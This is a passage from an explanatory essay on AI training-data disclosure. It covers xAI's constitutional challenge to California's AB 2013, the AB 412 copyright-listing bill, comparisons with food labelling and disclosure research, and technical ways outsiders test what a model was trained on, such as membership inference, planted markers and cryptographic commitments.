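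On xAI's compelled-speech claim, Bernal treated the summaries as probably commercial speech and applied intermediate scrutiny, which is harder for the state to meet than the Zauderer test. He still concluded that xAI had not shown it was likely to win. The ruling was based on a preliminary review of the evidence, and he later paused the case while xAI appealed.

On appeal, xAI revived the argument from the Vermont milk case. MLex's *California training data disclosure law unconstitutional, xAI tells US appeals court* (2026) reports that xAI told the Ninth Circuit California had put forward only one interest, "consumer curiosity". xAI said Bernal had accepted that this was not enough but speculated that the state might find a better interest. The company asked for strict scrutiny and argued that even a partial list of sources could show competitors what data to collect.

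California replied that the summaries contain ordinary facts about a product, which help people compare systems and judge where biases or limitations might come from. It added that xAI had not identified any trade secret it would have to publish. The Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, supported the state, arguing in *xAI v. Bonta* (Knight Institute, 2026) that courts should be lenient towards laws that give the public accurate information about commercial products.

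The state's defence has a weakness. Requiring less detail makes xAI's secrets safer, but it also makes it harder to believe that the summaries help anyone compare chatbots. If the attorney general accepted documents as general as OpenAI's, the trade-secret claim would suffer, as Sokhansanj notes, but the standard for other developers would also fall. The lawsuit therefore gives California a reason to read its own law narrowly, even if xAI loses.

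The Ninth Circuit heard the case on 18 November 2026. Judge Danielle Forrest asked the state's lawyer where California's power to demand information would end. The question is fair, because the law's list of required topics is "not limited to" the twelve it names. The court had not ruled by 28 November, and the duty to publish remained in force. The decision will settle only whether xAI gets temporary relief, but Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that legal experts fear a broad ruling could undo other AI disclosure laws, including ones that legislators have not yet passed.

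### AB 412 and the list of copyrighted works

An illustrator cannot learn from an AB 2013 summary whether Grok trained on a particular drawing. A second California bill, AB 412, would require developers to identify the registered copyrighted works they used. It stalled in 2025, and the state Senate was considering it again in June 2026.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, argues that nobody could comply with AB 412. In *California’s AB 412 Still Demands AI Developers Do The Impossible* (2026), republished by Techdirt, it points out that the US Copyright Office has no list of works that a computer can check against a dataset. Software companies can register code without showing it to the public, and a story on a web forum may carry no sign of who wrote it or whether anyone registered it. Amendments have exempted universities and government bodies, but EFF expects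 large companies to hire lawyers to cope with the bill and small developers to give up.

The group does not oppose disclosure in general. In 2024 one of its advocates, Hayley Tsukayama, compared AB 2013's requirements to an ingredients list, since reading one is easier than tasting a dish and guessing what is in it. AB 412's requirements are much more detailed, closer to tracing every ingredient to its source.

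Supporters of AB 412 say it would give creative workers some leverage against big technology companies. EFF answers that copyright owners already have good remedies, and that the number of lawsuits shows they know how to use them. But a copyright owner needs some reason to believe a company copied a work before suing over it, and a large publisher can investigate this far more easily than an illustrator can.

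EFF's argument is convincing for the open web, where a developer may have billions of pages of unknown ownership, but less so for books. The settlement between Anthropic and authors produced a searchable list of nearly 500,000 titles, which shows that a developer can identify works that came with titles and authors' names. A law could require lists for collections like these without requiring developers to list every forum post.

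Shen and colleagues describe another approach, "membership access", in which a copyright owner submits a work and the developer answers whether it is in the training data. The developer would not need to know who owns everything it collected, and the illustrator would get an answer about the drawing. But datasets can contain excerpts, translations and altered copies, so somebody would have to decide what counts as a match. An outsider also could not confirm a "no" without access to the data.

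## Where a dataset differs from a packaged food: what can be measured, who reads the label and who can check it

A shopper who doubts a calorie count can send the food to a laboratory, but an illustrator who is told by a developer that their work isn't in a dataset has no way to check. Food labels also list nutrients that everyone measures in the same way, and their readers mostly want to know the same few things. Dataset documentation contains fewer facts that can be measured in a standard way, and its readers want very different things from it.

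### Which dataset facts have a unit

A gram of saturated fat is the same in cheese as in a biscuit. Some facts about datasets can be measured almost as consistently, but others have no agreed unit.

| Fact | Usual unit or form | What can still vary |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Bytes, rows, images or tokens | Developers split text into tokens differently, so one book can give several counts |
| Dates | Calendar dates | A page collected in 2025 may date from 2005 |
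| Licence | The name of a standard licence | The person who granted it may not have owned the work |
| Source | A web address, or a dataset's name and version | A developer can name an archive, a site or a single page |
| Consent | None | People may agree to one use of their data and not another |
| Representativeness | None | It depends on whom the finished system will serve |

Suppose 18% of the speakers in a collection of voice recordings are over 65. (The figures are invented.) For a phone company with the same share of older customers, the collection is representative by age. For a hearing-aid maker, 72% of whose customers are over 65, it has a quarter of the older speakers it should:

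18 ÷ 72 = 0.25

A dataset's documentation could give the 18% and leave each reader to make the comparison. Food labels provide that comparison for most adults through the Daily Value, but nobody could set an equivalent for the share of older speakers in a dataset. The 18% can be calculated only if somebody recorded the speakers' ages, and web pages rarely give the age of their authors.

The contents of a dataset are also a poor guide to how the finished model behaves, whereas the sugar in a biscuit reaches whoever eats it. Shen and colleagues point out that a developer can give extra weight to under-represented examples during training, so representative data is neither necessary nor sufficient for an unbiased model.

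### Who would act on a dataset document

Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026), in *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience*, want companies to decide whom a disclosure is for and what decision it should inform. Disclosure researchers have disagreed on this question for two decades.

Fung, Graham and Weil (2007), in *Full Disclosure*, studied eighteen disclosure policies, including nutrition labels, company accounts and school report cards. They found that some worked, but that they were often ineffective or even counterproductive. In their account, people use new facts to change what they do, and the companies that disclosed the facts then change their own behaviour to stay competitive. The Transparency Policy Project calls this an action cycle, and it can fail at either step.

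The cycle works best when people see the information as part of a decision they already make, as they do with a nutrition panel when they pick up a packet. Companies must also notice the response and have a reason to act on it. Weil, Fung and colleagues (2006), in *The effectiveness of regulatory disclosure policies*, compared eight policies and called this fit with the routines of both users and companies the most important condition for success. The American Prospect's review of the book lists other conditions from it: a lack of information must contribute substantially to the problem, people must be able to agree on measures, and users must be willing and able to choose better.

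The law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider are much more pessimistic. *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (2010) blames the politics that produce disclosure laws, the incentives of companies that must comply, and above all ordinary people's limited ability to use what they receive. In *More Than You Wanted to Know*, Ben-Shahar (2014) concludes that disclosure "does not work, cannot be fixed, and can do more harm than good". American home loans support this view. Shen and colleagues cite research on borrowers who faced 50 different disclosure forms, and the forms did not curb predatory lending.

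This goes too far as a general rule. In *Defending Disclosure*, a reviewer in The Regulatory Review objects that the two professors ignore many cases where disclosure seems to work, and the trans fat line is probably one. Their argument is strongest where an ordinary person must study something complicated before making an unfamiliar choice, so whether it applies to dataset documents depends on who reads them.

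Few chatbot users could interpret a list of data sources, and those who disliked what they read might have no alternative. Shen and colleagues note that most large developers train on as much of the internet as possible, so every model that writes good news articles may have learned from copyrighted ones. A shopper who rejected a fatty salad dressing, by contrast, could choose a leaner one from the same shelf.

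Engineers are better placed, because they choose datasets repeatedly and understand the terms. Documentation can show them a dataset's limits, and it can help a company's compliance staff decide whether a planned use is lawful, according to a report by the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group (CDT, 2024). The report distinguishes documentation from transparency. A company may keep thorough records but publish little of what they contain. The records would then help its own engineers, but not engineers at another company who want to reuse the data.

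Rightsholders have the strongest reason to act. Longpre and colleagues explain that an American copyright claim depends partly on whether the accused had access to the work, so it matters which datasets a model was trained on and what they contained. More than 10,000 people signed Edward Phelan's petition *Protect creators' rights*, which asks the British government to make developers disclose the copyrighted works they use. The government replied in August 2026 that greater openness can help rightsholders assert their rights, but promised only to look at best practice.

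Journalists and academics could read dataset documentation on everyone else's behalf. At present they often have to study a substitute. Hugging Face's *Training Data Transparency in AI* recounts that the Washington Post analysed C4, a public collection of web text, because it could not examine the data behind ChatGPT. Shen and colleagues advise lawmakers to write disclosure rules with such intermediaries in mind. This is sensible because a reporter who finds one embarrassing source can reach many people who would never open the documentation.

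The action cycle works differently for these readers. A food company that loses customers can win them back with a better recipe, but a developer facing a rightsholder's claim may have to pay for what it has already done. That gives the developer a reason to clean up its future data, but also to disclose as little as possible now.

Some faults in data call for something other than a label. In *The Failed Reign of Mandated Disclosure* (2015), Ben-Shahar and Schneider advise policymakers to decide which problems need real regulation and then work out what kind would help. Disclosing the abuse images in LAION-5B, for example, would have done little for the children pictured unless somebody also removed the images.

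### What outsiders can learn from a model

Outsiders seldom have the dataset itself, so they have to work backwards from the model.

The main technique is membership inference, in which a tester tries to establish whether a particular text was in the training data. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word. Training on a text tends to make its words more probable, so high probabilities may be a sign that the model was trained on it. But predictable text also gets high probabilities even if the model was never trained on it, and the tester has to tell the two cases apart.

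Early tests of whether a model had been trained on a given text appeared more successful than they were. One widely used benchmark compared Wikipedia articles written before 1 January 2017, which the models had probably seen, with articles written after 1 January 2023, which they could not have seen. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a simple program that looked only at the words in the articles, without consulting a model, identified 94.7% of the older ones while wrongly flagging 5% of the newer ones. The benchmark had mostly measured how Wikipedia's subjects and style had changed.

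Wang and colleagues built a fairer test by stopping partway through a model's training. Because the developers had shuffled the data, the text already used and the text still to come were of the same kind. On models with up to 2.8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), none of six published methods told the two apart significantly better than chance. Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, had already found that such methods barely beat guessing in most settings.

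Far more computing power makes it somewhat easier to tell whether a text was in a model's training data. For *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (2025), Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues trained over 4,000 models for comparison. They measured success by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen training text scores higher than a randomly chosen unseen one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1. Their results stayed below 0.7 under ordinary training conditions.

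Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) provide the clearest measurement in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*. They repeated a late stage in the training of OLMo 2 1B, a small model whose developers had published its data and training recipe. They matched 7,814 pairs of similar documents and randomly chose one document from each pair to add to the training data. They then compared the result with the published model, which had not been trained on either document.

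Even with this ideal comparison, a test that wrongly flagged 1% of unseen documents caught only 3.8% of those the model had seen once. Suppose a publisher tests 100,000 documents, of which the developer used 200:

0.038 × 200 ≈ 8 correct accusations

0.01 × 99,800 = 998 false ones

Fewer than one accusation in a hundred would be right.

A document is easier to detect if the model saw it repeatedly in training. At the same false alarm rate, the test caught 79% of scientific papers that the model had seen eight times, though this figure is based on only about 100 pairs. Training on a set of documents is even easier to detect. With thirteen matched pairs, the chance of detecting it was 80%, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. A newspaper with thousands of articles might therefore be able to detect that a model trained on its work, while an illustrator with one drawing could not.

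But the newspaper would need similar articles that the model had not seen, the model's word probabilities and a closely matched comparison model. Banaei and colleagues needed 87 pairs instead of 13 when they used an earlier published version of the model for comparison. They also found that training on some scientific papers raised the scores of other papers the model had never seen, and that this rise was larger than the further rise from training on a paper itself. Without matched articles, the newspaper could mistake training on its competitors' work for training on its own.

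In court, the biggest difficulty is the risk of a false accusation. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* that nobody can calculate this risk without knowing how the same model would behave if it had not seen the text. For a commercial model, outsiders lack the data and training recipe they would need to find this out. Banaei and colleagues could do it only because OLMo's makers had disclosed both. The method therefore works best on developers who least need checking because they are already open about their data.

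### Models that complete texts they never saw

When a model reproduces a long passage word for word, that is stronger evidence. Zhang and colleagues accept it as proof of use if it could not plausibly happen by chance, but it is hard to say exactly what it proves.

In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) collected 50-token sequences that a model could finish when given the first half. They deleted every exact copy of these sequences from the training data and trained a new model from scratch. The new model still completed about 40% of the sequences. Some survived in the data as near-copies or fragments, and others followed a pattern, such as counting, that any good model could continue. When they also deleted partial matches, the completion rate fell to about 1%.

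Most of the surprising completions therefore came from the data, though not from an exact copy. In a second experiment, Liu and colleagues built training sets that had no overlap of a chosen length with a target text, and a model trained on them could still reproduce that text. A developer could thus truthfully state that a poem was not in its dataset, by one reasonable definition, even though its model could reproduce the poem. This problem hardly arises with food, because everyone agrees that a product made with chopped peanuts contains peanuts.

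### Planted markers

Owners can make their own texts easier to detect. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a publisher add a randomly chosen code to an article before posting it online. Suppose the publisher draws one code from a list of 1,000 and later asks how probable the model finds each of them. If the model never saw the code, the chance that it ranks the published one first is at most:

1 ÷ 1,000 = 0.001, or 0.1%

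This calculation requires no knowledge of the training data, only proof that the draw was random. It prevents false accusations, but detection also requires the model to have memorized the marker. In *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models* (2024), researchers hid invented sequences in books and trained a model with 1.3 billion parameters on them. Detection reached an AUC of 0.75 for long sequences, but only when a sequence was repeated 1,000 times in a book. Few novelists would accept so much repetition in a printed book, though a website could hide the text from human readers.

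A developer that removes duplicates from its data might also remove the markers, so *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024) varies the wording of each copy. The markers in *Subtle Injection for Ground-truth Inference of LLM Training Data* (2026) could still be detected with an AUC above 0.86 after full paraphrasing. A language model can also rewrite the whole text so that it carries a faint statistical pattern, though an author may not want a machine to rewrite the book. *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* (Fernandez, Sander and colleagues, 2025) found that this method works well on books but poorly on computer code.

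Markers protect only works that their owners marked before a developer collected them. They also cannot be used to check the rest of a public summary, such as the dataset's size or the date collection ended.

### Inspection and commitments

A regulator with access to the data could check much more, and it would not have to read everything. Take the collection of 200,000 books that made up 0.3% of a developer's text in the earlier example of the EU's threshold for naming public datasets. If an inspector draws 1,000 short passages at random from all the text, the chance that at least one comes from those books is:

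1 − 0.997^1,000 ≈ 0.95, or 95%

The inspector would still have to recognise the passage, and simple text searches can miss paraphrases and translations. Shen and colleagues warn of this in discussing a court order that let authors inspect OpenAI's training data. Shen and colleagues also doubt that agencies have the staff for this work, and point out that even food agencies with many scientists found it too expensive to verify many products.

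The developer could also show the inspector a cleaner dataset than the one it used. A cryptographic commitment can partly address this. Before training, the developer gives the regulator a hash of the dataset, a short digital fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the data. If the developer later presents different data, the fingerprints will not match. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) describes a version in which the verifier also holds fingerprints of the model at several points in its training. The verifier then checks randomly chosen parts of the training record on computers that cannot send the developer's secrets elsewhere.

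The regulator must also confirm that the committed data produced the model. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) uses the fact that a model briefly fits recent training examples unusually well. Copies saved at different moments can therefore show whether the model had just been trained on a particular text. Other researchers want a mathematical proof that reveals nothing about the data. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, describes a system in which the developer proves that its model came from the committed data and later answers auditors' questions about both. According to the survey, proving how a model was trained is substantially harder than proving that it produced a given answer.

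Even a perfect proof would leave some statements unchecked. *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* (2026) notes that these proofs generally assume the dataset is authentic, and that its own method cannot detect forged ones. A fingerprint also cannot show whether the people in a photograph agreed to its use. An inspector needs contracts and consent forms to check that, much as the FDA relies on a manufacturer's records to check added sugar.

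### The three gaps

Shen and colleagues divide the weaknesses of data disclosure laws into three gaps. The specification gap lies between what a law is meant to achieve and what it makes developers disclose. They list possible aims, the least disclosure that would serve each, and how anyone could verify it. Some of their entries are:

| Aim | Least disclosure needed | Who could check it |
|---|---|---|
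| Avoid products trained on personal data | A statement on whether the data includes any | Users have no thorough test |
| Learn whether one work or person is in the data | A yes-or-no lookup | Someone with access to the data |
| Know what the developer did to improve quality | A description of collection and processing | A regulator who inspects the code |
| Know that the developer respected licences | Licensing details | Regulators, mostly through owners' complaints |
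| Avoid products made with underpaid labour | Details of who labelled the data and their pay | Consumers cannot at present |

Judging whether data is representative requires a large random sample or the whole dataset, which is more than any of these. The laws in California and the EU mostly require descriptions, so they can serve the aims in the table that need only a description. They can't serve the illustrator, who needs a lookup. No law that Shen and colleagues examined required a lookup.

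The enforcement gap is the difference between what the law requires companies to disclose and what they accurately disclose. Shen and colleagues want one adequately funded agency in charge, with penalties that match the scale of the violation. They also advise against requiring statements that nobody can verify, unless the law creates a way to verify them. Applying that condition to every line could be too strict, because a false answer, unlike a blank, gives a whistleblower or a plaintiff something to disprove.

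A disclosure may not have its intended effect even if every statement in it is true. Readers may not understand it, may have no better product to choose, or may respond in ways that do not improve the data. A developer could also list thousands of sources in no useful order, or relabel sensitive data and keep using it.

### Orr's objection and a modest core

A complete list of sources would still not explain why a developer chose them, and Orr argues that this omission undermines the whole approach. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI run their own web crawlers, but outsiders do not know how the crawlers find new pages or decide which to collect first. Research on other crawlers shows that such settings can favour older, well-connected English-language sites run by institutions. In an earlier interview study of dataset creators, Orr (2024) found that datasets reflect their makers' personal judgments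 and trade-offs. He argues that documentation written afterwards makes these improvised decisions look orderly and hides the fact that the makers could have decided differently.

Some proposals would require only a modest core of documentation. Hugging Face's *AI Data Transparency Remarks for NAIAC Panel*, an opening statement to a US government advisory committee, proposes a minimum standard requiring developers to state which sources went into each dataset. Hugging Face concedes that this would not support full accountability but argues that other forms of regulation cannot work without it. Longpre and colleagues also call for regulators to set minimum standards for major developers, and say that assessing risks requires a record of where data came from.

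Food labels support, up to a point, the modest view that disclosure can help without giving reasons. The trans fat line on the nutrition panel helped to change recipes, even though the panel didn't include a manufacturer's reasons for using partially hydrogenated oil. Likewise, a newspaper needs to see its name on a dataset's list of sources to object to the use of its articles, but it doesn't need to know the developer's reasons for using them.

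Orr's objection is stronger for bias and quality. A list of hospitals would not have warned anyone that a model might learn to recognise the metal tokens on X-rays. But a compulsory question about reasons would probably get the vaguest answers on the form, and those answers would be the hardest to check. Internal records from the time of the decision would be better evidence. A regulator could ask for them, but it would first need the list of sources to know which records to request.
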